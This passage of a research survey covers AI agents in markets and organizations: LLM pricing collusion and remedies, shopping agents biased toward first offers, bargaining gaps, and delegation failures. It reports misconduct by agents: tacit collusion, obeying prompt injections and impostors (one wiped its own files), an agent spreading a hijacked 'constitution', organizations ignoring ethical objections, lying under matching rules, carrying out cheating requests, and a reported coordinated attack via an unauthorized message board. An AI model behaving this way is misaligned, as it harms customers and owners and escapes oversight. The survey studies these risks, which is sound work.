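Keppo and colleagues' own check with GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model, is a reason for doubt. They repeated the main comparisons with five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the 1.92 that would maximize the sellers' joint profit. At 2.31, sellers would get only about a seventh of the profit gain available to them. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, and would have earned roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. A seller that cared only about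 immediate profit would still charge about 1.47. The model apparently treated "patient" as "charge a lot" and "myopic" as "charge very little", and a profit-maximizing seller would do neither.

Fish and colleagues tried a gentler instruction, telling GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and found no effect on prices. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the undercutting prompt it was based on. Plans written under the new prompt were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because mentioning the future at all drew the agents' attention to it.

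The two findings are compatible. A discount factor of 0 means ignoring the future, whereas an agent that prefers earlier profit could still have a discount factor of 0.99. In this market, sellers are patient enough to sustain the joint-profit price if their discount factor is above about 0.4, so mildly impatient sellers could still collude. A more informative experiment would try many values on both sides of 0.4. If the agents reason roughly as the theory assumes, they should be unable to sustain the joint-profit price at discount factors below that threshold, and their behavior need not change much between 0.6 and 0.9.

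### Agents that can send messages

None of these experiments let the sellers communicate, which suits a test of tacit collusion, but deployed agents will often be able to contact each other by email or some other means. Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, a test in which language models manage simulated vending-machine businesses, published a 2026 experiment in which competing agents could communicate. According to Fish and colleagues, the models used this ability to collude.

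An agreement made in messages is easier to prove than a pattern in prices, because investigators can read it. It also matters more legally, because cartel cases commonly depend on evidence of an agreement. But we can learn little from the experiment about whether agents would reach the same prices without messaging each other, and a firm that blocked messages between pricing agents would still face the problem that Fish and colleagues found.

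### Testing remedies

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which left almost no profit. No firm would keep such an instruction voluntarily, and a regulator would have difficulty checking whether a firm had kept it. Asking the model whether it will collude is not an adequate safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

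Firms may also make their prompts more collusive without meaning to. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model repeatedly review two sellers' results and rewrite the strategic advice they were given. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the joint maximum, including in markets that the optimizer had not seen. Total profit barely changed, so the result mainly concerns how reliably the agents coordinate. Both sellers received the same advice, which resembles a software vendor supplying two competing shops more than two firms tuning their prompts separately.

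Garra compared three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. With the profit prompt and no remedy, the price index was 0.57. One remedy added a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties, though there were no penalties. With this warning, the index fell to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

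A second remedy was a real penalty that the agents knew nothing about. The program kept a running total of each seller's overcharges, which faded by 10% a period, and multiplied it by a probability of detection. That probability rose when prices had been high over the previous 25 periods. The program subtracted the result from the seller's profit and showed the agent only what was left. The index fell to 0.08, close to the competitive level. There were too few runs to read much into the exact difference between 0.24 and 0.08, but it makes sense that profit-seeking agents would respond when high prices stopped being profitable.

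Garra thus tested a warning and a penalty separately, whereas real competition law combines published rules with actual fines. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes something closer to this, a public "governance graph" for markets in which firms choose how much to produce. It builds on an earlier simulation in which language-model firms divided up the products without communicating directly. Under any such scheme, the regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate an overcharge. Garra's program could compute that price from the simulation's demand formula, but an actual authority would have to estimate it.

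The third remedy, which had the largest effect, added a seller that chose its price at random, close to the old competitive price. All seven runs with each prompt ended below the competitive price for the new market. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the third seller was another patient language model, and the three sellers charged more than two had. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and prompts, but it suggests that a new competitor helps customers more if it sets prices in a different way from the existing sellers.

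That is also the argument for encouraging firms to use different kinds of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues support it with their Q-learning results and connect it to field evidence from petrol stations. When the Q-learner had stopped learning, the lowest price at the end averaged only 2% above the competitive level. When it continued to learn, the figure was 8%, slightly more than for two language models with unequal data. Neither pairing settled on a stable price, but customers still overpaid when the Q-learner kept learning. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, mixing prompts did even less to keep prices down. When a seller with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, and the undercutting seller earned more than its rival.

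## What happens when agents buy, sell and bargain for people?

The experiments on collusion used a demand formula in place of customers. Real customers may use their own agents to search for sellers, question them and sometimes haggle. In simulated markets, such agents have often failed to make sellers compete harder because they settled on an early offer, even though they can look at more offers than a person has time for.

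### Ordering a meal in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole shopping trips, from search to payment. The larger of its two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own language-model agent. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants in one version and invented contractors in the other.

One invented customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent writes a search query, and the market returns restaurants in pages of ten, with names and short descriptions. The agent then messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities. Each restaurant's agent has the restaurant's menu and can answer questions or send a proposal listing items and a price. Alice's agent picks a proposal and pays without asking her to approve it.

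Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them for $10 at a restaurant with seating and music gives Alice a utility of $22 − $10 = $12. Buying them for $9 at a restaurant without music gives her −$9, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so a higher price counts as a loss even though the restaurant gains the same amount.

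Welfare is highest when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the welfare that three simple rules would achieve: picking at random among businesses with the right menu, picking the cheapest of those, and picking at random among businesses with both the right menu and the right amenities. When agents did their own searching, those running on commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the first two rules. When agents instead received the three best-matching businesses, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third rule and came very close to the maximum. These agents could evidently question businesses and complete a sensible purchase, and most of the welfare they lost in the realistic version, where they searched for themselves, came from the search.

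Consumer welfare in the restaurant market fell when the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early and get accepted.

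### Taking the first proposal

That explanation requires agents to favour early proposals, and they did. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first proposal to arrive won every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a business's place in the search results affects how often agents choose it. They used three identical businesses and changed only their order on the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three about equally often.

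The paper's summary reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors. Both of that model's percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may be based on as few as 15 choices. Every model showed the bias, so its direction is well supported, but its exact size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the bias hurts customers. Accepting the first proposal hurts them only if a better one would have followed. An agent that always took the first suitable proposal would do about as well as one choosing at random among suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that when they had three well-matched businesses, so price must have had some influence on their choices. A direct test would deliver the cheapest suitable proposal last and count how often agents chose it.

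If the bias toward the first reply is as strong as it looks, it could hurt sellers more than it hurts any one customer. Suppose three contractors each earn $40 a job and 100 customers use agents with GPT-4.1's habits. The contractor that always replies first gets about 60 jobs and earns $2,400, while the one that always replies third gets about 13 and earns $530. The slowest contractor would gain nearly $1,900 by moving into first place, so it would pay almost that much for a faster system. It would gain less by doing better work or cutting its price, because most customers have bought before its proposal arrives. If all three contractors buy faster systems, one of them still replies third, and they have all spent money without giving any customer better work or a lower price.

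All the models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 still find strong order effects, though they test an option's position on a list rather than when it arrives. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between two software tools with identical descriptions. With GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, the first-listed tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher, while Claude tended to choose the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers. In *PriceBench* (2026), which measures booking agents' preferences, a model must first pass a check that it isn't simply following the order of the options, because otherwise its choices wouldn't show whether it gives more weight to price or to quality.

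### Sellers that mislead

A business can also try to win customers through what it writes about itself. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions from the system so that the customer's agent might obey them instead of treating them as advertising.

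Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. These tricks were crude, but in *Advertising to Agents*, ordinary praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 points with the two GPT-5.4 models. Those models gave verifiable claims no more weight than praise. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions helped only one of the five models tested.

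Percentages like these are hard to compare across products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* proposes expressing the effect of a marketing phrase as the price premium it can offset. If shoppers' agents are as likely to choose a $55 kettle labelled "bestseller" as the same kettle unlabelled at $50, the label is worth $5 to the seller. A model whose choices depend little on price will produce large premiums even for weak phrases, so readers also have to consider the model's price sensitivity.

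### Bargaining with a weaker agent

When prices are negotiable, the result depends on how well each side's agent haggles. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the list price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

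To see how much money a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from list price | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
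| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak buyers paid up to about 2% more, and weak sellers took in about 9.5% less on average. The second figure is lost revenue, though Zhu and colleagues call it lost profit. A seller's costs don't fall when its price does, so a shop that buys an item for $85 and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 loses 9.5% of its revenue but 63% of its profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect property deals.

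Some agents broke their instructions by agreeing to pay more than their budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. A payment system can easily prevent this by refusing any sum above a limit, whatever the agent has agreed to.

A spending limit would not help a buyer whose budget is too generous. Buyers with budgets above the list price sometimes paid more than that price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Some of that gap may be automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only complete a deal at a discount.

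### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real owners and real goods. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained in the office's messaging system, with no human intervention.

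Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees handed over the goods afterward. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one of them, the buyer got a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

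In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Random assignment makes it likely that the better model caused the better deals. However, the price estimates come only from completed sales, and Opus may have found better opportunities. The p-values for the two price differences, 0.030 and 0.015, probably overstate the certainty, since deals within a run are not independent and there were only two mixed runs. We also can't predict from these figures what would happen if everyone switched to Opus, because an extra $2.68 for a seller is an extra $2.68 paid by a buyer. If both sides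 upgraded, most of the gain from haggling would cancel out.

Anthropic concludes that the people represented by Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's results for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate awareness of the disadvantage. The fairness ratings are better evidence. Someone who sells a bike for $38 can't tell from the deal itself that another agent would have got $65, so the price may seem fair.

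Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the number of sales or the prices. If that holds elsewhere, people with weak agents cannot make up for that weakness by writing tougher instructions.

### What a buyer's description gives away

A seller can charge each customer more if it knows the most that customer would pay. In Zhu and colleagues' study, buyer agents sometimes revealed this limit by stating their budgets. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether an agent also reveals the limit when it has no budget to state.

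Alavi and Nozari's buyer agents shopped for wireless headphones. Some were given a secret maximum price, one of six from $50 to $500. The others were given only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile who has spent thousands on a home listening setup. The researchers had assigned each description one of the same six maximums, but these buyers never saw it. After each conversation, a separate agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

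For every $100 increase in the assigned maximum, the estimate rose by $100 with descriptions but by only $21 with secret budgets. Individual estimates made with descriptions missed by $48 on average, but they put the six types of customer in the right order.

Alavi and Nozari then removed every mention of the customer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from the transcripts. The estimate still rose by $93 per $100, because the way an agent shops also reveals its customer. An agent shopping for a student dwells on whether a better model is worth another $40, whereas one shopping for an audiophile asks about technical specifications and doesn't hesitate at $399.99.

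The experiment measured how well a seller's agent could work out what customers would pay, not what it charged them. The agent had a fixed price list, could offer up to 10% off and was told not to push expensive products. In Zhu and colleagues' study, sellers that knew a buyer's budget raised their offers towards it. A seller that did both could overcharge some customers without coordinating with any competitor. How well this would work on real people is uncertain, because the experiment scored the agent's estimates against the researchers' own guesses about what such customers would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every part, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting customers it plays itself.

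Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction can stop this leak, because the agent reveals information about its customer by doing its job well. They suggest changing the system around the agent, for example by adding an intermediary that shops anonymously for many people. Their comparison also suggests a simpler option, which is to give the agent a secret number but no life story. A buyer set up this way gave away far less, though it also knew less about what its customer would like.

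### Rules for markets full of agents

Stock exchanges have already been through a race for speed. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest trader can profit from prices that others haven't yet updated, so trading firms spend heavily to save microseconds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews one proposed solution, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and trades them all at one price. An order gains no advantage by arriving slightly earlier, so traders have to compete on price.

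The drawback is delay, because no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge considers this serious for shares, and in her model, batch auctions rank below both ordinary exchanges and venues that hide their orders. She discloses a tie to a company developing one of the venues that hide orders. The delay would matter much less for a restaurant order, because menu prices rarely change within a minute and few customers would mind their agent waiting that long for every proposal to come in.

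Batching alone would not make agents compare the proposals. If ten arrive together, the program must still list them in the prompt in some order, and a model with the habits of GPT-5.4-mini might take the first one. Shuffling the order would remove the advantage of replying fastest, since no seller could secure the top place, but a cheaper or better proposal would still have too little advantage. The market could also use ordinary code to discard proposals that lack a required item and sort the rest by price. That would work for flautas, but less well for a contractor, whose quality is harder to score.

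An auction avoids the problem because a fixed rule determines the winner. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies an auction in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's question. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers, and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. Each agent's value for the job is its expected reward minus its costs, so it profits only if it bids less than that value. As a result, the job can go to an agent that values it less than another bidder does. If one agent values the job at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 8 and bids 7, the second wins and the market gets 80% of the value it could have had.

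In the worst case, this kind of auction achieves a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Close competition improves the guarantee. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the expected highest value, the auction achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best possible. With α = 0.5, that is about 82%. Trivedi and colleagues expect such competition to be common, because developers often train cheap models to imitate the best ones, and in their simulations the losses were often much smaller than the worst case.

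Those guarantees cover who wins but not the price, so they don't protect against bidders that keep their bids low together, as some of Fish and colleagues' agents did. They also assume that every agent bids in its own best interest given how the others bid. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether language-model agents respond to incentives this way. It tests rules that assign participants to places from ranked lists of preferences, as some cities do with pupils and schools. Rules under which an honest ranking is always the best strategy worked even better with agents than with people. Where a false ranking could get them a better place, the agents lied thoroughly, and they were less honest than people even under a rule that people often feel safe answering truthfully. A market designer who borrows a rule from human institutions therefore can't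 count on agents to overlook its loopholes.

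## What happens when agents delegate work to one another in organizations?

Companies link agents into groups that divide a job by delegating parts of it to one another. In experiments, some of these groups have achieved more than a single agent could, but instructions and ethical limits can get lost as work passes between agents, and agents that review each other's work often approve it too readily.

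A designer can impose delegation by programming a manager agent to assign work to subordinates. Agents can also start delegating on their own, for example by asking another agent for help without being told to. Most experiments impose delegation, so they can show how agents behave in a hierarchy but not whether agents would build one. Sometimes both happen at once, as when the designer fixes the jobs but the agents decide whose messages to ignore.

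It helps to describe an organization of agents by what share of the decisions each agent makes, who reviews the result, and how long the chain is, measured as the number of hand-overs between a person's instruction and the action. In the financial-report example from *Distributional AGI Safety*, two hand-overs occur before the search for company filings begins.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose an instruction goes through five hand-overs, each with a 95% chance of preserving it. If the hand-overs are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the instruction survives all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten hand-overs, the probability falls to about 0.60.

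If a reviewer compares the final result with the original instruction and corrects 80% of the errors, the five-step chain fails about 4.5% of the time instead of 23%. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. If all the agents run on one model, and every error comes from phrases that model always misreads, the five agents get each instruction right or wrong together. The chain then preserves 95% of instructions instead of 77%, but a reviewer running on the same model corrects none of the errors.

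The reviewer also has to check the evidence behind an answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticized each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding a round of criticism can therefore make a group less accurate.

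The best-known catalogue of such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven popular systems for running several agents together. It identified 14 kinds of failure from traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. The final version built the list from 150 traces and covers more than 1,600. Its annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

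The catalogue has three groups of failures: faults in the system's design, such as ambiguous instructions; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and poor verification, such as approving a wrong answer. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an earlier version of the catalogue, based on about 200 traces. These percentages don't measure how often systems fail. Although poor verification has the smallest share, checking isn't necessarily least important, since a good check might have caught many failures in the other two groups.

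Researchers need to compare failed runs with successful ones to find out which faults matter, because agents may also ignore each other in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared them using Cemri and colleagues' list and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure at the task. A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it is more useful for tracing how an error spreads than for judging which errors are harmless.

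### Organizations compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of well-behaved agents behaves at least as well as any one of them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly used its Claude models.

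In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Its agents had job titles and emailed each other. Each task was based on conduct that US regulators had acted against, such as discriminatory lending by a bank. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved one another's work. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

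For the consultancy tasks, a language model graded each proposal's business value and ethics, basing the ethics score on the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored much higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the job more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organizations also gave the organizations' proposals lower ethics scores, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

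The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Agents with broader jobs did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Shen and colleagues had designed the consultancy's roles, but the agents decided whom to leave out. In the software team, one coder devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a second coder for approval. The second coder approved the plan, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

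Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows how much higher or lower organizations scored than single agents, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
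| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, organizations were barely less ethical than single agents in two of the three settings, but they also had almost no business advantage. Organizations' higher business scores and lower ethics scores may be largely the same effect, since the tasks put the two goals in conflict. In the news task, for instance, the researchers gave misinformation more views on average, so a program that was better at attracting views would tend to recommend more of it.

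The gap also depended on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but the two GPT models didn't show a consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organizations, while GPT-5-mini's organizations struggled to send emails in the right format. Within the consultancy, changing the number of agents or who reported to whom made little difference. These results, from five 2025 models, are a good reason to test an organization separately from its members, but they don't establish that AI organizations are generally less ethical.

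### A shop with a manager

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a single agent, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things too cheaply. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

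After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. The manager, Cash, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Although Cash formally made all of these decisions, Claudius usually got what it asked for, so counting approvals would greatly overstate the manager's influence.

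Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until the researchers changed their instructions.

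The shop started to make money, but its manager, Cash, probably contributed little to this. The models, tools and instructions had changed too, and employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic suspects that the shop improved despite Cash, and attributes more of the improvement to a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent, Clothius, which made custom T-shirts and other merchandise, also worked out better than Cash, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Throughout, Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything.

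### Whose instructions count

During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department supported one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected CEO. The project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for this sort of confusion. They gave six agents email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual computers, and each agent had a human owner. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make things go wrong.

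The agents obeyed most harmless-looking requests from strangers. One gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email containing it. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in a shared chat channel, an agent detected the impersonation because the account number didn't match. When the researcher did the same in a new private channel, the agent accepted the false identity and wiped its own memory and instruction files.

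Shapira and colleagues argue that these agents have no reliable way to represent whom they serve and whose requests should come first. An agent's instructions may name its owner, but the language model receives both those instructions and a stranger's claim to be the owner as text. Delegation makes this harder because an agent that receives an order from another agent has to work out where the order originally came from.

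One researcher exploited this by persuading an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document. The researcher could edit the document at any time and added new instructions to it. Ash followed some of them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which might have let the researcher control that agent too.

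Agents sometimes helped one another without being prompted. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing them for information, and Mira said it would stop complying. But the research team found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have complied again the next time.

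In another case, the same two agents failed to check each other independently. An email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their judgment by asking that same account, then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. If the email had been true, both would have been wrong because they had trusted an account the impostor controlled.

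The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Shapira and colleagues used software called OpenClaw and, against its guidance, gave strangers direct access to the agents. The agents rarely started work on their own and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently.

A much larger group of agents organized itself in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says about 1,200 agents were involved, all running in separate environments.

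### People who delegate to machines

Even if agents pass on an instruction perfectly, the person at the start of the chain may have asked for something dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating makes people more likely to do this. People saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

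About 95% of participants who reported die rolls themselves were honest. Other participants had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. The share who asked for honest reports was about 75% when they had to specify what the program should report for each number, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

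Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. The 15% figure should be read with caution, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly, so the way they counted honest people can't explain the whole drop.

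In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But language models carried out about 95% of requests for full cheating in the die game and about 60% in a second game, where people could underreport income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

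The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Most of the models still usually complied after a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when added to the end of the user's instructions. A company would have to write such a ban for each task, and in an organization like Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the agent dividing up the work might not pass it on.

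Delegating to a machine can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an improvement in a game where players contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing a human delegate tended to pick whoever would give the least to others, so people also use human delegates to avoid being generous themselves.

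## Do populations of agents become alike?

The agents in a population may be alike from the start because they run on the same model, or they may become alike by interacting. People and models may also grow more alike by learning from each other's output. Experiments provide good evidence that shared models and interaction reduce variety, at least in simple tasks. There is much less evidence that people and models are making each other more alike.

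### Many copies of one model

Averaging many judgments normally cancels out individual errors. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors, r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every agent makes the same error. Suppose N agents each make an estimate whose error has variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(s²/N)(1 + (N − 1)r)

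With 1,000 agents and r = 0.2, the variance is (s²/1,000) × 200.8, or about s²/5, which is what five independent agents would give. Adding a million more agents would barely reduce it, because it can't fall below r × s².

Each agent's error has a part shared with the other agents and an individual part, and r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging cancels only the individual parts. If agents valuing a house are typically off by $10,000, the average of 1,000 valuations is typically off by about $300 when the errors are independent, but by about $4,500 when r is 0.2.

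That value of r is only an illustration. The best-known study of similarity among language models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), measured how similar the models' answers were in meaning, not r. It had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. A separate model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compared embeddings to score similarity. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

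Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, which raises their similarity score even if they express different ideas, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that r is 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this effect. Neither study collected human answers to the same questions, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied.

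The content of the answers is easier to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figure was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other topics would probably give less extreme results. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that a firm could make its agents less alike without switching models.

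The shopping agents favored the first proposal they received. This bias is more relevant evidence than similar metaphors, which do no economic harm, because models from different companies shared it and it determined who got paid.

### The naming game

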